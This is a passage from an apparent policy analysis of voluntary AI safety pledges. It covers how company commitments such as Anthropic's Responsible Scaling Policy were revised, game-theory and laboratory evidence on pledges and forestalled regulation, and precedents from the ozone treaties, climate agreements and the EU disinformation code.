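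A cautious lawyer might have suggested some of the rewording. In September 2025, the month Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Google DeepMind revised a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a substantial acceleration, while the new one mentioned only "historical rates". The company also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". But the same revision let DeepMind weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it, and OpenAI had added a clause about competitors that April. These clauses suggest the companies were worried about their rivals at least as much as about legislators.

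Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, had the most weakenings, with 56 against 4 strengthenings. It came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report two other reasons for the change. One was the worry about falling behind less careful rivals. The other was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is close to a ratchet effect inside one company, since an honest measurement led to a stricter obligation later, and it arose without any law.

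Anthropic had also tried to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy outside the scope of SB 53. On 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it became the first major developer to publish its plans for complying with the law. It put them in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". If regulators accept this separation, Anthropic can promise more in the voluntary policy without risking a fine for breaking the compliance framework.

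This separation protects ambitious promises from the ratchet effect, but it also keeps them away from the law that was supposed to enforce them under the ratchet strategy. At least some promises have moved from voluntary policies into compliance documents. Zhu found that Anthropic's commitments on security audits had done so, although the company didn't make that connection in its account of the revision.

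### A race with an optional pledge

A company can also respond to the prospect of enforcement by refusing to sign. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) treats the freedom to refuse as an advantage. In its model, pairs of developers race for a prize of 10,000 over about 100 rounds. A safe developer spends 1 per round on precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer spends nothing and moves at speed 1.5 but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

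If the risk of disaster is 60%, two safe developers earn about 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn about 31 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one can expect about 61, while the safe one gets almost nothing, so the developers again face a prisoner's dilemma.

At these speeds, the dilemma arises when the risk is between roughly 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers who copy successful rivals gradually become more cautious on their own. Below it, cutting corners is better for both developers in the model.

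Han and colleagues then let developers sign a pledge to act safely, which takes effect only if both sign. If a signatory cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that punishes the other also slows itself down. Nobody punishes a developer that never signed.

In a model of 100 developers that copy one another's successes, the dominant strategy in the lower part of the dilemma range is to sign the pledge, keep it and punish signatories who break it. When the risk is low, developers who openly refuse to sign do best. Penalising all unsafe work also makes developers safer, but it suppresses risk-taking in low-risk cases, where it is useful under the model's assumptions. The pledge avoids this because it doesn't penalise developers who haven't signed.

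The results depend heavily on the penalty. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. In the version with an outside institution, halving the penalty made the pledge less effective in the dilemma range. The results are therefore no evidence that pledges without a penalty, such as those of 2023, 2024 and 2026, would work. The EU's Code of Practice, which is optional but backed by fines, is closer to the pledges in the model.

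Two assumptions make the freedom to refuse look better than it would be for frontier AI. The model assumes that signatories can tell who cheated, which is the hard part in practice. It also counts only the developers' gains and losses. In the model, the unsafe developer loses its winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, which is why a 30% risk can be worth taking. If a disaster could kill members of the public, it would be hard to defend a rule that exempts anyone who declines to sign.

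Signatories in the main version of the model also cut corners whenever the other developer refuses to sign. Anthropic's new policy has a milder version of this condition. According to Williams and Freund, the company will adopt some stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

### Pledges under peer review

Publicity is a much weaker sanction than a fine or a loss of speed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested its effect in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, using 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They examined whether a review process like the one in the Paris climate agreement would make people contribute more to a common goal.

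The students played in groups of five. Each had five black chips worth €0.10 and fifteen red chips worth €1, and could keep chips or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily to zero at 100 chips. Each red chip contributed beyond the fiftieth therefore cost its owner €1 and returned only an expected €0.45 to the owner, but an expected €2.25 to the whole group.

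Players proposed a group target, pledged individual amounts, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see everyone else's choices. Some groups played without a review. In the others, players graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades didn't affect anyone's money. The grading came before the contributions, between the two stages or at the end, depending on the group.

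Review raised targets and pledges more than it raised contributions. Players who expected grades before or after contributing proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than players without a review, who proposed 79 on average. Grading at the end raised contributions the most. They were 19% higher than without a review, a difference of only borderline statistical significance, and the average chance of the loss fell from 84% to 62%. The other two timings made no significant difference.

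In every version, the groups on average pledged less than their target and gave less than they had pledged. Low pledges almost always led to low contributions, while high pledges only sometimes led to high ones. A strict AI pledge may likewise be necessary for good conduct but not sufficient.

When grading came at the end, players gave worse marks to people who had pledged more but contributed the same amount. That is a fair way to judge broken promises, but it also gives a cautious player a reason to promise less. A company that expects scorecards on its pledge might also promise less, even if no law is coming.

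A laboratory game played by students for small sums can't establish how AI companies would behave. It may also overstate how well peer review works, because the students could see exactly how much everyone had given, and nobody scoring an AI company from the outside has such exact information.

### How much to ask and how many sign

A few selfish players caused much of the damage in the experiment. Across the 11 most successful groups, only one player gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six least successful groups averaged 1.66 such players each, and the more cooperative players then cut back too. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that a strict agreement among only the willing isn't enough for a problem like climate change, because outsiders benefit from the members' restraint anyway. The same problem may apply to a strict pledge signed only by willing companies.

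For AI, the trade-off depends on how much a stricter pledge reduces the risk and who signs it. Suppose each of ten developers has a 5% chance of causing a severe accident in a year. A weak pledge that all ten sign cuts this to 4%, which leaves 0.40 expected accidents a year. A strict pledge cuts each signatory's risk to 1%. If four companies sign it, the expected number falls to 0.34, so the strict pledge is better. If only two sign, the number is 0.42 and the weak pledge is better.

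This calculation assumes that the companies are equally dangerous. If the strict pledge attracts only those that were already careful, it achieves much less. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate clubs offer their members something outsiders can't have, such as special trade terms. A government could similarly reserve certain contracts for AI companies that accept an audit, which would let it ask for more without losing as many signatories.

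### Drafting the next pledge

Better drafting can reduce some of these problems. A review date helps with the ratchet effect, especially if the pledge also specifies how the terms will change. A company has little reason to hide what it can do if its own performance won't determine its next target. Officials could announce at the signing, for instance, that the minimum in two years will be whatever the median company is doing then. With a dozen companies, no single one can move the median far. The EU's Code has a simpler form of review, requiring companies to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months.

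A weak pledge can stay in place because nobody has a reason to reopen it. If it has an expiry date, the companies have to renew it, perhaps on stricter terms, or let it lapse in public. A fixed term may also reassure a company that is afraid of making a permanent promise. But the pledge could expire before a law is ready.

Measurable terms, those that an outsider could show a company had broken, expose decoupling. They should also cover revisions. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions didn't clearly identify 64% of the material changes (70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings). Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. For one Anthropic revision, a marked-up text showed all five material changes, but the summaries published with the revision didn't clearly identify two of them.

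An outside verifier can catch cheating that a company's own documents wouldn't reveal, but SB 53 doesn't provide one. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Seoul text doesn't even protect whistleblowers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A verifier's report also achieves little if it is nobody's job to read it and respond, and naming an agency solves that problem. In Han and colleagues' terms, the agency could become the institution that punishes cheats, if a law gives it the power.

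A clause saying that the pledge doesn't replace law is meant to prevent forestalling, where a voluntary measure makes a binding one less likely. Legislators can quote the clause when a company argues that its pledge has made a law unnecessary, though it doesn't oblige anyone to pass one.

Finally, protection for early movers counters the ratchet effect by rewarding ambitious promises. Freixas and colleagues found that, when higher bonuses make hiding more costly, the planner should offer at least as large a bonus in the first period as it would in a one-off deal. In the example of the developer choosing between four and ten tests, an extra benefit of $1.5 million for promising ten would be enough to make it choose ten. The benefit might be credit under a later law for work already done, or a chance to correct honest breaches of promises that go beyond the legal minimum. Officials would have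 to define the second protection narrowly to avoid excusing carelessness as well.

The next table scores the three pledges on these features. "Partly" means that the text deals with the problem but leaves an important gap.

| Feature | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | No | Partly: a deadline for frameworks, but none for reviewing the pledge | Partly: regular meetings, but no date |
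| Expiry date | Partly: lasts until similar regulation is in force, with no fixed date | No | No |
| Measurable terms | Partly: some concrete promises, others vague | Partly: thresholds required, but each company sets its own | No: with no deadline, a missing auditor is never overdue |
| Outside verifier | No: outsiders test models, not compliance | No: each company decides what role outsiders have | Partly: an external auditor, but no duty to publish its findings |
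| Named agency to enforce it | No | No | No |
| Says it doesn't replace law | Yes: calls itself a first step towards binding rules | No | Partly: codification "may make sense" over time |
| Protection for early movers | No | No | No |

Only one of the 21 entries is a clear yes, and it concerns a statement of intent. Some of the gaps are mainly for governments to close. They could name an agency, set a review date and protect early movers without asking the companies to promise anything more.

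## How weak pledges can forestall stronger rules

A pledge can forestall a law in three ways. The public may think someone is dealing with the problem and stop asking for a law. Officials may consider the job done once the pledge is signed and turn to other issues. Companies may cite the pledge when they ask legislators not to regulate them. In each case, the pledge makes a difference only if it sways people who might otherwise have supported a law. A legislator who would have voted against any AI law may cite the pledge, but it didn't change his vote.

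### What pledges do to public demand

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. In a 2019 article for Stanford GSB, Malhotra said such programmes may signal that companies are trying to solve the problem themselves and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

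The ratchet strategy relies on campaigners to keep pushing after the companies have signed, so the result for activists should worry anyone pursuing it. Members of a conservation society presumably care more than the average voter about what companies do, yet a modest programme softened their demands too.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Campaigners usually want every company to sign, because those that do face pressure from rivals that don't. But people may also be most likely to believe the problem is solved when every company has signed.

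Corporate action could make a law seem unnecessary, but it could also alert people to a problem that needs one. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of these possibilities, using contested practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The results suggest that announcing a change in corporate practice can increase public support for legislation.

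Both findings could be true if the number of companies taking part matters. If only a few companies change, they show that the change is affordable and make the rest look negligent, whereas if all of them change, a law seems less necessary. California's SB 53, which turned the leading AI developers' voluntary practice into a duty for all large ones, fits the first pattern. Participation in the 2026 accord is also partial, because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

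Experiments on environmental programmes can't show how people react to AI pledges, and stating a preference is not the same as voting on it. The November exit poll on AI and data centres gives no sign that the accord five weeks earlier had calmed the public. But some voters were probably thinking about electricity bills, so the poll doesn't isolate the accord's effect.

### Officials who may not want more

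A signing ceremony gives officials something to announce, whereas a bill takes months and can fail in public. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*, the linguist Emily Bender suspected this motive behind the 2023 White House commitments, saying the administration might feel "stymied by the split Congress" and want to look as if it was acting. But the White House said at the time that it would keep pursuing bipartisan legislation, and its executive order that October temporarily made some of the promises mandatory. The 2023 pledge is therefore a poor example of officials stopping once they had signatures.

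Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, argue that policymakers often play an "institutional game", promoting a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show. Research on decoupling usually assumes instead that whoever demands a policy wants organisations to carry it out.

Researchers who studied auditing and accounting metrics think organisations can harm themselves by taking these too seriously. They studied a development charity whose British head office introduced a count of "beneficiaries" to satisfy donors who wanted evidence of good management. The Asian office took the count so seriously that it dropped small experimental projects suited to local conditions and repeated old ones that raised the total. It could report more toilets, but there was hardly any evidence that people's health had improved.

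Ramoglou and colleagues exclude policies that express ethical principles, such as protecting people or the environment, so their argument applies to AI safety only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. A president who calls a pledge "morally binding" and praises self-policing may be signaling to companies that he expects little of them. If so, the ratchet strategy lacks an official willing to take its third step, attaching the pledge to law. The charity's experience also suggests that this signal can fail to reach the staff who carry out the pledge. A safety team that never hears it may conduct an audit that nobody at the signing expected.

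Intentions are hard to observe, but officials who want a pledge to work can easily show it by taking steps the 2026 accord omits, such as setting a date or naming an agency to receive the reports.

### Pledging just enough

Companies have sometimes been frank about the third route. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes the technical director of an American appliance makers' association, who said the only way to avoid government regulation was "to move faster than the government". It also cites six securities firms that tightened their controls on derivatives in 1995 to prevent legal restrictions, and Union Carbide, which used the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

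The theory by Maxwell and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in 2000, explains how much a company will promise for this purpose. It models the contest as a three-stage game. First, companies choose how far to restrain themselves. Second, consumers see this choice and decide whether to enter politics, which takes money and effort because they have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they enter, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Third, the companies make and sell their products under whatever restraints now apply.

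Companies that look ahead can exploit the effort it takes to campaign for a law. They can offer less than the law would bring, as long as they offer enough that the extra gain from a law is no longer worth campaigning for.

Suppose a points scale measures how strict the safety rules are. Each point is worth $10 million to the public and costs the companies $7 million. A campaign for a law costs the public $32 million, and resisting it costs the companies $10 million. Without a pledge, the campaign wins an eight-point law. The public gains $80 million, or $48 million after the cost of the campaign, and the companies lose $66 million, including the cost of resisting.

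Now suppose the companies bind themselves to six points before anyone campaigns. In the model, the public then lobbies less and the companies lobby more, so a law would add fewer points than it would without the pledge, but the total would still be higher. If each pledged point raises the final total by a fifth of a point, a campaign would bring the total to 9.2 points, worth $92 million, or $60 million after costs. The six pledged points are already worth $60 million, so the public has no reason to campaign. The companies pay $42 million instead of $66 million, and the public is $12 million better off.

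The next table repeats the sum for other campaign costs, in millions of dollars.

| Cost of a campaign | Pledge needed to prevent it | Cost of that pledge to the companies | Outcome | Public's net gain | Public's net gain if pledges were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5 points | 66.5 | Companies refuse and fight; law of 8 points | 76 | 76 |
| 8 | 9 points | 63 | Pledge | 90 | 72 |
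| 32 | 6 points | 42 | Pledge | 60 | 48 |
| 56 | 3 points | 21 | Pledge | 30 | 24 |
| 80 | None | 0 | No pledge and no law | 0 | 0 |

The harder it is to campaign for stronger rules, the weaker the pledge companies need to forestall them. But very cheap campaigning can leave the public worse off. When the cost of campaigning falls from $8 million to $4 million, a pledge strong enough to forestall the rules would cost the companies more than losing the fight, so they don't make one, and the public's gain drops from $90 million to $76 million. For this reason, Maxwell and colleagues caution governments that subsidise consumer advocates.

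On these terms, forestalling is good for everybody. Maxwell and colleagues prove this in general, provided that one side's spending on lobbying doesn't greatly change how effective the other side's spending is. They concede that the public could lose if self-regulation weakened the public's threat to campaign. They also find that the law a campaign would win is too weak, because each member of a large public is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. A pledge that improves on such a law may therefore still fall short of what society needs.

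The model also assumes that the pledge is binding. A company might bind itself by building cleaner equipment into its factory, for example, or by selling a conservation group the legal right to decide how it logs a forest. An AI company's written policy is much easier to undo. If the companies in the example deliver only three of their six points, the public gets $30 million, less than the $48 million it would have had from campaigning. For the public to break even, they would have to deliver 4.8 points, or 80% of the promise.

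The damage depends on people believing the pledge, because a public that expected the company to fall short would campaign for a law anyway. Decoupling and forestalling therefore make each other worse. The less outsiders can tell about what a company does, the less it has to give up to prevent a law. Withdrawing a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, has a similar effect, because by then the campaigners who would have fought for a law may have disbanded or moved on, and would have to organise again.

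Companies can forestall more campaigns for stronger rules when they act together. Each would rather leave the restraint to its rivals, so companies deciding alone may never make a pledge that would benefit the industry as a whole. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition law should let companies coordinate such restraints as long as their condition about lobbying holds. A joint signing at the White House solves the companies' coordination problem, which helps if they keep the pledge but makes it easier to forestall stronger rules if they don't.

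### What toxic chemicals suggest about the threat

Maxwell and colleagues use American data on toxic chemicals to test one part of the theory, that a stronger threat of regulation produces more voluntary restraint. Releases of 17 then-unregulated chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers measure the threat in each state by its conservation group membership per person, and states with higher membership had lower releases per dollar of industrial output.

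A law requiring factories to report their releases of hundreds of chemicals may have helped. Congress had passed it earlier, and the first figures became public in June 1989. In the model, such disclosure makes campaigning easier, which pushes companies to do more on their own. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency added a voluntary programme for the same 17 chemicals, with no penalty for missing its targets. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42% over the next three years, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that factories had to report.

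Nobody collected comparable data before 1987, so no one can say how much of the fall the reporting law caused, and critics accused the agency of overstating the programme's results. If the pattern is real, though, campaigners who can't yet win a law on AI safety would do well to push for compulsory reporting of safety incidents, which California and New York now require. The reports would make the next campaign easier and the next pledge stronger.

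If companies promise only as much as they must to forestall regulation, as the theory holds, the soft wording of the 2026 accord suggests that its signatories saw little danger of a federal law that autumn.

### The accord and the Senate

The evidence that the accord forestalled a law starts with how it was presented. The president offered self-policing as the way to handle the problem, and the signers supported writing the accord into law only "over time". Within two days, a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 1 October 2026). The Senate passed two of his other bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency, so a general refusal to help Warner is an unlikely explanation.

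But Republican senators were already blocking and questioning AI bills before there was an accord to cite. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. The companies would have been in charge of using it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul of Kentucky objected for reasons that did not depend on a pledge. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

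The more serious effort was a bipartisan bill that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have created a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would have overridden state AI laws. The bill was stronger than anything in the accord, so a pledge that stopped it from passing would have done real harm.

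The talks were in trouble well before the signing. By 11 September, Gold (2026) had reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go, and Stan says the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) then reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the election. Their article appeared before dawn in Washington on 29 September, and Trump and the executives signed the accord later that day.

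The accord could have influenced senators before it happened, if they heard it was coming and lost their appetite for a difficult negotiation. Ordinary political disagreement is a less speculative explanation. In mid-September, The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* carried a Reuters interview with Warner alongside the views of two House Republicans. Roger Williams of Texas wanted to start "by letting the private sector see how they can compete", and Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he favored limited government. Supporters of regulation were also divided, for reasons unrelated to the accord. Warner declined to endorse the Klobuchar and Cruz bill as a first step because he thought too much of it dealt with disclosing incidents after they had happened.

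### Opposition and legislation in the states

Utah's HB 286 is better evidence of plain opposition to a bill than of a pledge forestalling one. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would have required safety plans, reports of safety incidents within 15 days and child protection plans for popular chatbots, and would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent its letter against the bill on 12 February 2026, more than seven months before the accord. The letter called the bill "unfixable", which makes it unlikely that the office thought a good enough pledge had made the bill unnecessary.

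In June the Utah bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. A week earlier, he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, had signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws. Many things affect a primary, but the administration's opposition evidently hadn't made him unelectable, and many state officials still wanted to legislate after three years of voluntary commitments.

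The wider record since 2023 is also evidence that weak pledges do not strongly forestall stronger rules. California and New York enacted frontier safety laws after most of the leading developers had signed both earlier pledges. The FTC continued its investigation after the signing, although that is better evidence of willingness to enforce an existing law than of support for new rules. In November Trahan was still revising the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic, which signed the accord, has drafted its own federal bill.

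The pledges might still have delayed these laws or softened them. California and New York, for example, made the promise to publish compulsory but not the promise to stop. But governors' vetoes and industry lobbying can explain that softening without the pledges, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### When the alternative was nothing

Defenders of weak pledges reply that there was usually no law to forestall. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) supports them with a model of agreements in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to companies that meet environmental goals. Earlier work had treated such agreements as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible, in which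 case the agreement did not prevent the tax.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a game-theory paper by Egorov and Harstad, concludes that when there is no public regulator, activists gain from the possibility of self-regulation because they can win it through a boycott. When there is a regulator, the company regulates itself to keep the regulator away, and activists continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely. Whether a pledge helps campaigners or sets them back can therefore depend on whether their country's government is able and willing to act.

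The earlier inequality, v > (p − q)V, makes the defenders' point precise. A pledge can lower the chance of getting the law by at most p, the chance without the pledge. If the law is worth ten times as much as the pledge and had less than a 10% chance of passing without it, the pledge is worth having even if it eliminates that chance.

That argument is strong for a single session of Congress but weaker over several. Suppose a law has a 5% chance of passing in each of five years, or about a 23% chance overall. If the pledge halves the yearly chance to 2.5%, the overall chance falls to about 12%. That loss of nearly 11 percentage points is just enough to outweigh the pledge's benefit if the law would be worth ten times as much. A defender of the pledge who judges each year separately would miss this, because the chance of a law is small in any single year.

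In September 2026, the chance of a federal law that year was probably very low, which supports the accord's defenders. The chance is higher in the next Congress, where a bill will still need some Republican votes. If the accord forestalls anything, it will most likely do so then, by giving a few undecided Republicans a respectable reason to wait.

### Telling forestalling from opposition

An experiment modelled on the one by Malhotra and colleagues could separate the two, which counting failed bills can't do because both produce the same count. Researchers would tell a random half of their respondents about the accord and ask everyone whether they support compulsory audits. If 60% of the uninformed half supported them, reliably detecting a five-point drop among the informed would take about 1,500 people in each half. Researchers could also tell half of the informed group that the accord has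 no penalty or deadline. If support for compulsory audits recovered among those people, campaigners could undo some of the forestalling by publicising what the accord leaves out.

Voting records could also help test whether the accord reduces support for binding rules. The accord covers internal controls and outside audits but not whistleblower protection or public incident reports. Legislators who oppose regulation in general should resist bills on all four subjects. If the accord is what reduces support, support should fall more for compulsory audits, which legislators can now call redundant, than for whistleblower protection. The comparison would have to account for cost, since companies may fight audits harder even without the accord.

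A senator who opposes stronger rules because he thinks the accord is sufficient should be able to name a failure that would change his mind, such as a signatory with no auditor after a year. If he can't, he is probably citing the pledge for convenience. Cruz and Thune are the obvious senators to ask, because both were negotiating a bill with a duty of care before the accord existed. If either now opposes a similar bill and argues that the companies have already promised to take care, that would be the clearest sign so far that a pledge had turned a senator against stronger rules.

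## What happened when other fields began with weak commitments

Governments and companies in other fields have started with promises that nobody could enforce, and some of those promises later became strict rules. On ozone and climate, governments made promises to one another, and no higher authority could legislate if they fell short. AI companies make their promises to governments that can pass laws, which should make it easier to tighten the commitments.

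### Ozone

In the 1970s chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that the signatories promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate" measures, without specifying any. That promise was as vague as anything in the AI pledges, but the convention also set out how its members could adopt binding protocols later.

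Two months after countries signed the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits this discovery with spurring governments to agree on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two and a half years after the convention. The protocol required developed countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1999. Firm evidence that CFCs were causing the hole came only after governments had agreed to this cut.

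They then tightened the rule in 1990, agreeing to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000, and again in 1992, when they brought the date forward to 1996. Developed countries went from a promise without numbers to a ban in just under 11 years.

They could move this fast partly because of an unusual voting rule. Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But two-thirds of the members can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and six months after formal notice their decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. Since 1990 the two-thirds has had to include a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries. DeSombre is astonished that so little had been written about this procedure, which produced many of the most dramatic changes.

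Industry also came to support international regulation. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Jehn (2026) lists it with Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden as countries that regulated before there was a global deal. American producers expected stricter rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. DuPont, the largest producer, had about a quarter of the world market and in 1980 had patented a process for making a leading substitute, according to Dialogue Earth. But the substitute was expensive and unlikely to sell while CFCs remained legal. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international regulation offered DuPont a more profitable market just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. Jehn also finds that the major producers backed the phase-out only once they had substitutes.

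The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that this was meant to stop producers from moving their factories to those countries. Negotiators were unsure how such restrictions would fit with world trade law, according to an oral history published by ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats.

Restrictions of this kind become more powerful as membership grows. Suppose staying out saves a country $30 million in conversion costs but loses it $1 million in trade for every 1% of the world market that has joined. Staying out still pays when members make up 20% of the market, but at 60% it costs twice what it saves.

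Developing countries also got more time and a fund to cover their costs. In 2000, DeSombre thought the large ones might still refuse to phase out CFCs, and smuggling was profitable. But by 2010, all 142 developing countries had completed the phase-out, according to the International Science Council. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reports that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the least severe in over two decades. The ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The hole's size varies with the weather, so one good year proves little, but 2025 was the second in a row, and the WMO expects a full recovery within decades (Deutschlandfunk, *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten*, 2026).

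DeSombre thinks that by starting weak, governments got a stronger agreement, and got it earlier, than if they had waited to negotiate until they could accept serious cuts. This is the best historical support for starting with weak commitments and strengthening them later, though the ozone hole might have pushed governments into a treaty even without the Vienna Convention. DeSombre also warns against expecting the same elsewhere. The ozone-depleting chemicals were few and had limited uses, the science was easier to settle than in most environmental disputes, and the companies that made the chemicals could also sell substitutes.

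### Climate

Governments used the same approach for climate change. In the UN Framework Convention of May 1992, industrialised countries accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Five and a half years later, in the Kyoto Protocol, they agreed to binding limits for 2008–2012 that together were about 5% below 1990 levels. The protocol took effect in February 2005, nearly 13 years after the convention was agreed.

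The Kyoto Protocol penalized a country that exceeded its emissions limit by requiring it to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%. But a country could escape the penalty by leaving or by refusing a target for the next period. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia took no targets after 2012. Countries outside the protocol faced no trade restrictions like those for CFCs, and developing countries, including China, had no limits.

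In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments went back to setting their own targets. Each country is legally required to submit a new pledge every five years, but not to meet it. Under the agreement, each pledge "will" go further than the last. The negotiators gave up binding limits and in exchange got nearly every country to take part.

The pledges have since become stricter, but not enough to limit warming to 1.5°C. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected their pledges to lead to warming of 3–3.5°C this century. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3–2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. A change in method accounted for about 0.1°C of that drop, and the programme expected the American withdrawal from the agreement, which took effect in January 2026, to cancel another 0.1°C. The pledges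 would cut emissions in 2035 by about 15% from 2019 levels, while limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a 55% cut.

Countries are not on course to keep even these pledges. The same report projects 2.8°C of warming under existing policies. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in their laboratory game, where review raised pledges more than contributions. Many countries also submitted their latest pledges late, with only 13 of 195 parties meeting the deadline of 10 February 2025.

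A country can still make its own pledge binding at home. In December 2020 the EU pledged to cut its emissions to at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030, and it wrote the target into law the following year. International commitments have tightened more slowly because the whole economy depends on fossil fuels and no dominant producer stood to gain from banning them, whereas DuPont stood to gain from a ban on CFCs.

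### Online disinformation

The EU's code on disinformation is closer to the AI pledges because large technology companies signed it, and some of them, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, have also signed AI pledges. According to the European Commission, platforms and other companies agreed on the first version in 2018. They signed a stronger one in 2022, aiming to have it recognised under the Digital Services Act, a law that requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create for society. The recognition took effect on 1 July 2025, nearly seven years after the first version.

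The code is still optional, but signing now has legal consequences. According to the European Commission, a large platform that fully adheres to the code can cite its adherence as a suitable way of reducing risk under the Act, and independent auditors check every year whether it has kept its commitments. The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice work in a similar way.

However, the signatories had always been free to choose which of the code's 128 measures to accept. X left the code in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice*. Others stayed but withdrew from some measures in early 2025, just before the commitments became auditable. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) added up the measures that 11 services had accepted and found that the total fell from 855 to 586, or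 by 31%.

| Subject of the measures | Accepted in 2022 | Accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Transparency website | 154 | 139 | −10% |
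| Joint task force | 66 | 63 | −5% |

The platforms mostly kept their promises to attend meetings and maintain a website, but dropped many that would have cost money or given outsiders more access. Microsoft's advertising service, for example, gave up measures that allowed outside audits of its reports. YouTube and Google Search withdrew from every fact-checking measure, saying these were not a relevant or practicable way for them to reduce the risk. TikTok kept some of its fact-checking promises on condition that similar services did the same.

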